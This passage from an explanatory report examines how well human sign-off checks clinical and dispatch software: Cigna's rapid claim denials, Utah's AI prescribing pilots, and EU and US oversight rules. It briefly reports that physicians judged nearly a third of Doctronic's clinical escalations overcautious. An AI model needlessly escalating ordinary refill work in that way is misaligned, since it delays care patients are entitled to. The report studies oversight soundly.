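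The mix of cases differs as well. The Lahore researchers made half of the recommendations wrong for some doctors, which is a good way to measure how people respond to errors but provides little evidence about the net effect of a tool that is right nine times in ten. In the Spanish consultations, the software helped most on the hardest cases, but doctors did 7.7 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. Most visits to a family doctor are presumably more like the easy cases. However, the researchers defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors had got wrong, so chance alone would produce some of this pattern.

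Hospitals can't plant errors in advice about real patients, but they could hide the software's advice in a random half of cases, as Copenhagen's trial did with its alerts. Specialists could later identify the cases where the advice was wrong. Comparing doctors' decisions in those cases, with and without the advice shown, would measure how much the software's actual errors harm decisions in real clinical work.

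## Cigna and Utah: when a doctor's approval is a real check

Hospitals and dispatch centres rarely publish how long people look at a recommendation before they approve it. The best-known figures come from health insurance, where doctors at the American insurer Cigna signed denials that software had prepared. The doctors were deciding whether Cigna would pay for treatment patients had already received, not what care to give, so a wrong denial left the patient with a bill. Utah is now using the same arrangement, in which software prepares a decision and a licensed doctor approves it, to test AI that prescribes drugs.

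### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one acceptable. When a claim arrives, the software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they match, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign a denial.

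In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A person reading at normal speed can read about five words in that time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average rate. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

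One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain. A $350 blood test showed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna's letter said the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

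Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a denial. At that rate, appeals would expose at most one in 20 wrong denials, unless wrongly denied patients are more likely to appeal than others. A small number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the denials were right.

Cigna built the system to save money on small claims. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna had paid every claim for one nervous-system test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

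A four-minute review of each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. Such a review may still have been affordable. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, four minutes costs about $13, a tenth of the saving from each denied nerve test, though requesting the patient's records would add to this.

### Cigna's defence and the court case

Cigna told ProPublica that it built the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied nobody care. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it.

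This defence has some merit. If a health plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes is enough to decide the claim, and neither reading the patient's file nor having a doctor sign would add anything. But the letters gave a medical reason over a doctor's name, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. It is hard to defend signing so quickly if the signature is supposed to show that a doctor reviewed the claim.

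For claims like these, doctors would probably do more good by examining the rules. One mistaken rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions, and nobody will find it by signing denials 50 at a time. A doctor could instead spend an hour on whether bone pain should justify a vitamin D test, then check a sample of the resulting denials. However, reviewing the rules and a sample would not satisfy a law that requires a doctor to review each case.

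The filing belongs to *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the main claim, for unpaid benefits, and three of the six original plaintiffs. The two surviving claims were that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and that it violated California's unfair competition law. According to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two.

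Later that month the two sides proposed a new timetable in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and written arguments on that question would continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027 and had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so better evidence about the sign-off times may emerge.

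### Who may deny, and how carefully

California already allowed only licensed physicians and other competent licensed professionals to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and the plaintiffs rely on that rule. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an algorithm may not itself deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and it must take account of the individual patient's clinical history, not only data about groups. The professional who decides must consider that history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

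Several states passed related laws in 2025. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas prohibits using automated systems to make adverse decisions "wholly or partly". Maryland's law resembles California's. Nebraska only prohibits insurers from making an algorithm the sole basis for a denial.

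These laws differ in how much they regulate the quality of the review. In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that a doctor's glance and signature mean the algorithm was not the sole basis for the decision. The Californian and Arizonan rules describe what the reviewer must do, and nobody could do it in 1.2 seconds. But neither sets a minimum time, forbids speed targets or makes insurers report how often their doctors disagree with the software. A doctor could appear to comply by keeping the patient's history open for two minutes without paying attention to it.

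The laws restrict denials and leave insurers free to approve claims automatically. That seems right, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial harms the patient, who usually doesn't appeal. A bigger gap is that state insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

### Utah: from every prescription to a weekly sample

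While those states were requiring doctors to decide, Utah began testing how far doctors' involvement can be reduced. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot, running until 5 October 2027, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults.

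The patient supplies photographs of their face and answers questions, and the software chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week.

From patient 101 onwards, the physician can therefore correct a bad prescription but no longer stop it. Acne seems a sensible place to try this, since patients can usually stop using an unsuitable cream without lasting harm, and the pilot excludes severe cases. One of the overseeing physicians is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, which is less reassuring. The law professor Sara Gerke points out that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the software needed approval from the federal Food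 and Drug Administration.

An earlier pilot carries more risk. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. A patient photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks it against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The drugs covered include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose safe dose depends partly on kidney function.

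Physicians review every decision in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot, which the board had learned about only after the state signed the agreement. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused their request to suspend the pilot, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

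### What Doctronic's results show about the reviewers

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, based on a small number of cases that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of the clinical escalations were overcautious.

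The 91% is encouraging because physicians who query the other 9% of the recommendations are evidently reading them.

The 97% agreement rate is much weaker evidence because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also examined the renewals that the first had approved and queried 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations.

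The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The software may be as good as a physician, or two physicians given the same summary may often disagree about whether a renewal is safe, which would make agreement with either a poor test. The American College of Physicians also warned in a published letter that agreement rates alone do not establish safety.

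Other evidence favours the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, records no serious safety incidents and rates none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

Under the agreement, the state will not take licensing action against a provider who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The doctor named on a renewal may therefore have made no decision about it, so an investigator should not treat the name as evidence of approval. The agreement requires Doctronic to label these renewals as coming from an AI system, so pharmacists will know their source. Patients can still sue the company.

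### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the physician in the acne pilot reviews 100 prescriptions and finds no errors. If the software's true error rate is *p*, the chance of 100 error-free cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. A clean record therefore rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anything lower. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives the approximate limit.

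An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 errors in 10,000 patients, which may be tolerable for acne cream. Rare but dangerous errors are harder to rule out. If the software makes one such error per 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that none will occur among the first 500.

The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only a fraction *d* of them, the chance that any one case reveals an error is *p* × *d*, and the limit becomes three divided by the product of *d* and the number of cases.

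| Share of errors the reviewer notices | Highest likely error rate after 100 clean cases | After 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 22% | 13% | 2.7% |
| None | No limit | No limit |

The lower rows are realistic. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and doctors rejected only half of the wrong recommendations. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students caught 22% of the dangerous drugs when the software pointed them to the wrong drug. At Cigna's reported speed the last row may apply, in which case 300,000 signatures would be no better evidence than one.

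Clean reviews also cover only the software version and patients reviewed. If Nolla updates its model after patient 400, or starts to attract patients with different skin conditions, the earlier cases are weaker evidence of how well the software will handle later ones.

The number of reviews matters too. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians check every renewal for the 1,000 patients in the second phase, and if they found no errors, the limit would be 0.3%. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. If so, it would review about 100 patients, and the limit would be 3%.

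Weekly samples take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose Nolla's software eventually issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. Each week's sample would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A physician who notices every error in the sample would find the first one after between five and six weeks on average, by which time the software would have issued about 11 wrong prescriptions. A physician who notices half would need about twice as long.

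### What the doctor needs

A doctor's approval is a real check if the doctor would probably have refused had the recommendation been wrong. The doctor needs the time, information and competence to notice an error, as well as the power to refuse and the freedom to do so without a penalty. A doctor who lacks any one of these can fail to stop an error.

Cigna's critics have stressed how little time doctors had to review cases, and the problem extended beyond PxDx. In an investigation reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a former medical director named Day described a target of four minutes for deciding whether to authorise treatment in advance. Colleagues told Day they could not do the job well in that time.

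Utah's reviewers may have enough time but too little information. The Doctronic physicians judged each renewal on what the software had gathered. If it never asked a patient about dizzy spells, a physician could study its summary at length and still have no reason to suspect them. The state considered making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and its slides for the board list improved requirements on records among later changes.

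Competence means more than a licence, since a licensed physician may know little about acne. (European law explicitly requires organisations to give the oversight of high-risk AI to competent people.)

A doctor's power to refuse depends on what happens after the refusal. In Doctronic's pilot, a refusal leads to a second opinion. That is reasonable, but some approvals should get one too, because otherwise only refusals can be overturned.

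Doctors can be penalised for refusing to sign even without a formal sanction. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. A director who spent five minutes on one doubtful claim could have signed about 250 others in that time, and the scorecard would have shown only the lower case count.

### Testing approval from the logs

Some of these conditions leave traces in ordinary records.

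| Condition | What the log can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long each case was open before approval | A doctor who leaves the screen open and does something else |
| Information | Which notes, photographs and test results the doctor opened | Facts that nobody collected |
| Competence | Share of planted errors the doctor catches | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
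| Power to refuse | Refusal rate, and how often someone reverses a refusal | Doctors who have stopped trying |
| No penalty | Extra time and steps that a refusal takes | Pressure through targets, pay or conversations with managers |

A very short review time can show that a doctor did not read the case, but a long one is only weak evidence of a careful review. Insurers and regulators should look at the time spent on each case, because an average can hide a doctor who reads one case in ten carefully and signs off on the rest with little or no review.

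A refusal rate means little without some idea of how many recommendations deserve refusal. Nolla has provided a rough estimate by reporting that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure is close to 96%, a physician who reviews 100 similar cases should disagree with about four, and the chance of no disagreements is about 2%. No disagreements in the first stage would therefore be a reason to check whether the physician was paying attention, although the software may have improved since the company's test, or the first 100 patients may be unusually simple.

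Planted errors are the most direct test, because they measure the fraction *d* the sampling arithmetic depends on. Nolla or the state could mix 20 invented patients into the physician's queue, each with a treatment that a competent doctor should reject, such as one with an ingredient the patient is allergic to. No real patient would be at risk, because the software would discard these prescriptions even if the physician approved them. If the physician caught 18 of the 20, the true detection rate would very likely be above 72%, and the limit after 500 clean cases would rise only from 0.6% to about 0.8%. If the physician caught only four, Utah would know, before it let the software prescribe alone, not to rely on the reviews.

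## European and American rules on human oversight of dispatch and clinical AI

The European Union's AI Act will require dispatch centres to assign oversight of AI to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these rules do not apply yet. Under American law, software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check the reasoning behind its advice.

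### Which tools the AI Act covers

The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In Copenhagen, Corti would be the provider and the emergency medical service the deployer. The Swedish dispatch service helped develop its own risk tool, so it might have both sets of duties.

The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and a list called Annex III sets out many of the uses that count. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or decides who gets them first, and systems for triaging emergency patients. (The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) split this into five types, one of which is software to "dispatch emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Nobody dispatches a triage system,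 so this looks like a drafting slip.)

One example of a high-risk system in the Commission's draft guidelines is an assistant that transcribes a call as it happens, compares it with earlier calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The Copenhagen software closely fits this description. The Swedish tool would also be high-risk because it sets priorities, as would a European version of Seattle's prompts because it would evaluate calls.

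Most other clinical AI is not listed in Annex III and is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Software like Cigna's would apparently not be high-risk at all. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks or sets prices for health insurance, but the draft guidelines exclude software that checks whether a claim is valid.

It is less clear whether the Act covers older, rule-based software. The program that proposes a priority for each Swedish call classifies emergency calls, but the Act does not treat every set of fixed rules as AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies, so fixed rules are not necessarily exempt.

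### When the rules start

The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New system with a use listed in Annex III, such as dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
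| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

A system counts as older if the provider supplied the first unit of that type and model before the rules applied to it. Copenhagen's software has been in routine use since autumn 2020, so the service could have until August 2030 to comply if the software's design stays the same.

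The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining a model on recent calls would be a significant change to its design, so a provider worried about losing the exemption may keep selling a model that no longer fits the calls coming in. The exemption spares dispatch centres from replacing working software at short notice, but a fixed end date for everyone would have done that too.

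Some dispatch tools may also qualify as medical devices, and it is then unclear which of the two dates applies. In its draft, the European Commission writes that such a tool is "also" high-risk under the product rules, which suggests that both sets of rules apply and the earlier date governs. In the next sentence, it treats Annex III as the fallback when the product rules do not apply, which suggests that the later date governs. A cautious provider would work towards the earlier date, December 2027.

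For medical devices, the content of the rules may also change. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. It could limit requirements such as logging and the design of human oversight, but not the deployer's duties, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

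### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's rule on human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable the overseers, as appropriate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
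- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Overriding and stopping the AI are the easy parts of human oversight in dispatch. A Copenhagen dispatcher can already ignore an alert, and the centre can turn the alerts off and keep answering calls as before.

Interpreting the output is harder. The Copenhagen alert shows neither reasons nor a level of confidence, and the Swedish dispatchers made little use of the colours of their marks. The Act requires the instructions for use to state a system's accuracy, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does not require that figure to appear on the dispatcher's screen.

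The duty on automation bias seems the weakest of the five. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, but a person who is fully aware of the bias can still follow wrong advice, as the trained doctors in Lahore did.

The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is more promising. If a provider's own tests show that dispatchers catch only one in five planted errors, a regulator could reasonably argue that the design fails Article 14, however many warnings it displays. But Article 14 does not require providers to run such tests.

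According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time, but a reviewer who has 1.2 seconds per case arguably lacks that support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents.

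Training duties outside this article have weakened. Until July 2026, the Act required every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, and the European Union adds that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Act still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

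Article 26 would also require a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people to tell them so. Seattle's callers do not know that software analyses what they say, and a European centre could not lawfully leave its own callers unaware of this once the rules apply. The article does not specify when centres must tell callers. Centres may try to rely on public notices, though it is doubtful whether a notice informs a caller who never saw it.

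### Whether an advisory tool can escape

A provider might hope to avoid all this by arguing that its tool only gives advice. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
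- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

Under the draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and a provider cannot exempt it "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists as high-risk software that alerts call-takers to urgent calls waiting in a queue, even though a person makes every decision about priority.

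The conditions lead to much the same result when applied to real tools. The Copenhagen alert cannot count as preparatory, because the European Commission limits that condition to general information and excludes any "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". The Swedish mark is not a narrow procedural task, because it ranks patients. It is probably also ruled out because no system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health, and the Swedish model uses a patient's age, sex and answers to estimate whether they will be admitted to hospital or die.

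Under the guidelines, whether a tool materially influences decisions depends on what its provider intends it to do. Corti therefore could not show that its alerts lack such influence by citing the Copenhagen trial, which found no significant effect on whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest.

A tool that gives feedback after the person has decided, as AI Consult does in Nairobi, is more likely to qualify, because the draft guidelines accept software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. But the guidelines also say that an improvement must not change the position of the people affected, so a check on live calls would probably not qualify. For example, if a nurse gives a caller low priority after noting that the patient is unconscious, flagging the contradiction resembles quality assurance, but its purpose is to get the patient an ambulance sooner. Software that reviews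 completed calls, as Corti's did in Seattle in 2022, might qualify as long as it does not profile the dispatchers.

The boundary of point 5(d) is least certain for tools that identify keywords. The Commission excludes a tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and identifies relevant keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. A developer could therefore replace the words "Suspect cardiac arrest" with highlights on "blue lips" and "not breathing" in the transcript. Someone would still have chosen which words matter, and a dispatcher who sees them highlighted will infer cardiac arrest. However, the Commission treats keyword extraction as high-risk in its police example, where the purpose is to assess urgency. The Commission should specify in the final guidelines whether selective highlighting counts as evaluation.

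The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database, and a regulator can later demand the documents, reclassify the system and impose a fine. The July amendments kept the database but shortened the entries. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds, so a dispatch centre or a journalist can see which condition a provider relied on but not why the provider thought it was met.

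The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance company's guide, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

### Whether the log must contain a name or a reason

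High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists what an entry must contain for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), but not for most other systems.

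| Part of an override record | Dispatch system | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | Not listed | The input that led to a match |
| When | Not listed | Start and end of each use |
| Who checked the result | Not listed | Identity of each person who verified it |
| What that person decided | Not listed | Not listed |
| Why | Not listed | Not listed |

Dispatch logs arguably must contain more than the table suggests. A centre can hardly monitor a system that advises dispatchers without knowing whether they took the advice, so an override might be an event "relevant" to monitoring. This reading is sensible for the dispatcher's decision, but it doesn't easily extend to the dispatcher's name, because the legislators required names in one case and left them out of the others.

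There may be a narrow reason why the EU AI Act treats biometric and dispatch logs differently. The Act normally requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, and the log records who they were. Dispatch has no such step, so there is no verifier to name. Still, a dispatch log reading "alert shown 14:03:20, alert closed 14:03:24" could arguably comply.

There is also a case for leaving names out, because a log of every dispatcher's overrides is a record of staff performance. The Copenhagen researchers avoided comparing individuals partly to keep the dispatchers' cooperation. Omitting names may make little practical difference, since dispatch centres normally know who handled each call and can match the call times to the log.

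The missing reason for an override is harder to replace, but a general duty to give one would probably produce the same poor data as the drug alerts. A better rule would require the log to store the recommendation, the model version, the decision and a user code, and would require reasons only where overrides are rare and the stakes are high. Centres can do this without waiting for the law. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, advises organisations to document a named reviewer and their authority to decide, and warns that an organisational chart is not enough.

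Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Data protection law or national rules on medical records may change these periods. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years.

Six months is too short a time to keep dispatch logs. The Swedish trial collected roughly 126 overrides over 46 months and needed all of them for even an imprecise estimate of their value. At that rate, a centre that deleted its logs after six months would have about 16 overrides at any time, too few to learn much from. An investigation may also begin late. Cigna's patient with bone pain waited seven months for an independent reviewer to overturn the denial. A regulator could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" must be longer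 in emergency care, and the Commission could settle this in the guidelines it still has to write on these articles.

### The American test: can the clinician check the advice?

In the United States, much depends on whether software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
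- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to judge when to expect enforcement.

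To meet the fourth condition, the software must give the clinician a plain account of the information it used, how it reached the recommendation and how well it performed in testing. A score alone is not enough. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet the condition, because someone who must act within minutes has little time to review this account. The FDA also links urgency to automation bias, since people under time pressure are more likely to accept what the software suggests.

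Two hypothetical tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, show how the fourth condition applies. The first monitors a ward patient's records and sends the nurse an alarm reading "high risk of sepsis". The tool is advisory because the nurse can dismiss the alarm, but it gives no reasons and requires an immediate response, so it fails the condition on both grounds and would be a device. The second is used when a doctor is planning treatment for a stable patient with an infection. It shows the patient's test results beside a published guideline, lists the treatment options and links to the evidence for each. This tool could fall outside device regulation.

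The January revision relaxed one requirement that matters for the second tool. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options, but oversight depends more on the clinician's ability to check the basis for the recommendation.

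Dispatch alerts fit the exemption badly. The Copenhagen alert appears during an emergency call and shows no reasons, so it would fail the fourth condition. A dispatcher without clinical qualifications also might not count as a health care professional. It is less clear whether a prompt like Seattle's is a medical device at all, because it suggests where to send a call rather than what is wrong with the patient.

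The time-critical rule seems right, but the rest of the test is too optimistic about how people use explanations. It depends on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but they may not do so, or may do it badly. Lyell's students missed dangerous drugs even though they could open a handbook with one click, and the dermatology doctors often abandoned correct answers after reading the source passages.

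The American test also rewards a developer for explaining its software by removing the regulator. Under the European rules, an explanation helps to satisfy the oversight duty but leaves the classification unchanged. The American approach spares simple and transparent tools the cost of review, which is a real advantage for something like a guideline viewer. But software outside the device definition has no FDA duty to log overrides or show that clinicians catch its errors. (State laws on insurance denials regulate a different decision, whether to pay.)

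### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

The argument is that a rule relying on human oversight gives a false sense of security. Experiments suggest that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. An agency can still adopt a flawed tool because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when one gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The rule therefore makes it easier to use tools that should never have been approved.

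Seattle shows how this could happen. Its fire department responds to concerns about its prompts by pointing to the dispatcher's authority. Dispatchers do have that authority, but it is not evidence that the prompts are safe.

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. In Seattle, this would have meant testing the prompts on past calls, measuring how many incorrect prompts dispatchers rejected, and submitting the results to the council before December 2023.

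The first step of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim about dispatch and clinical care. Copenhagen's dispatchers were usually right when they disagreed with an alert, and Nairobi's clinical officers rejected bad advice more often than good advice. The Swedish dispatchers, however, were not selective in this way. How well people oversee a tool depends on the tool and the task, which is a good reason to demand evidence for each one, as Green does.

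Human oversight rules are still worth keeping alongside that demand. People who approve a tool in advance cannot anticipate a patient lying outdoors in the cold, and a dispatcher who knows about the cold needs the power to ignore the tool's ranking. A legal right to override also gives staff some protection against a manager who wants them to follow every recommendation. If legislators repealed Article 14 without replacing it, centres would have fewer reasons to control their tools and would probably keep buying them.

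Democratic approval also has drawbacks. A council may take a year to decide on a tool that would have helped patients in the meantime, and its members may not be able to judge the evidence. But the Utah licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the state had signed the agreement, and it is hard to see how telling the board so late helped patients.

The AI Act already includes a little of what Green wants. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. It does not require public approval or evidence that the oversight works. Providers of dispatch systems check their own compliance, without an outside body. The most useful single addition would be a test of what share of planted errors ordinary dispatchers catch, with the result printed in the instructions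 for use. The Commission could recommend this test in its guidelines as a way to show that people can oversee a system "effectively".

### England's clinical safety officers

England had a form of institutional oversight before the current AI tools. Two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, each require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training who is responsible for managing the risks the software poses to patients.

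The officer's work centres on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what the organisation does about it. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An entry in the log for a cardiac arrest alert might look like this invented example.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Dispatcher ignores a correct alert |
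| Possible cause | Most earlier alerts were false |
| Possible harm | Caller starts CPR late, or not at all |
| Control | Dispatcher asks again about consciousness and breathing after every alert |
| Evidence that the control works | Monthly audit of recordings |

The last row is the most valuable because an officer with the recordings can tell whether the control works across the centre, whereas one dispatcher sees too few alerts to judge. If the audit found that dispatchers repeated the questions after only half the alerts, the officer could press for more training or a different screen without having to decide whether any dispatcher was at fault.

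The officer works for the manufacturer or the health service, however, and may come under pressure to accept a system that managers have already bought. The standards also lack the public approval that Green wants. The officer answers for the safety of the system, not for each decision made with it. If a dispatcher ignores a correct alert and the patient dies, the hazard log will show whether the service had foreseen this and what it had planned to do. An investigator would need the record of the call to find out who ignored the alert and what they knew at the time.

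## After an incident: what an override record shows and whom it exposes

If a patient comes to harm after a doctor rejected correct advice, the patient's lawyer will want the override record. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people blame a doctor more for a mistake if AI had detected the problem. A record made partly to protect staff can therefore be used against them, and staff who know this have a reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

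### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Each participant received one of five versions at random. One version left out AI, and in the others the AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too. Some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

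| Version of the brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, error rate given | About one-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed, because its finding suggests that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist had been specifically warned to look again. But they did not know how many earlier warnings had been false.

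The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "no bleed" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that error rates correct this assumption and create sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI. A low rate may also have suggested that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

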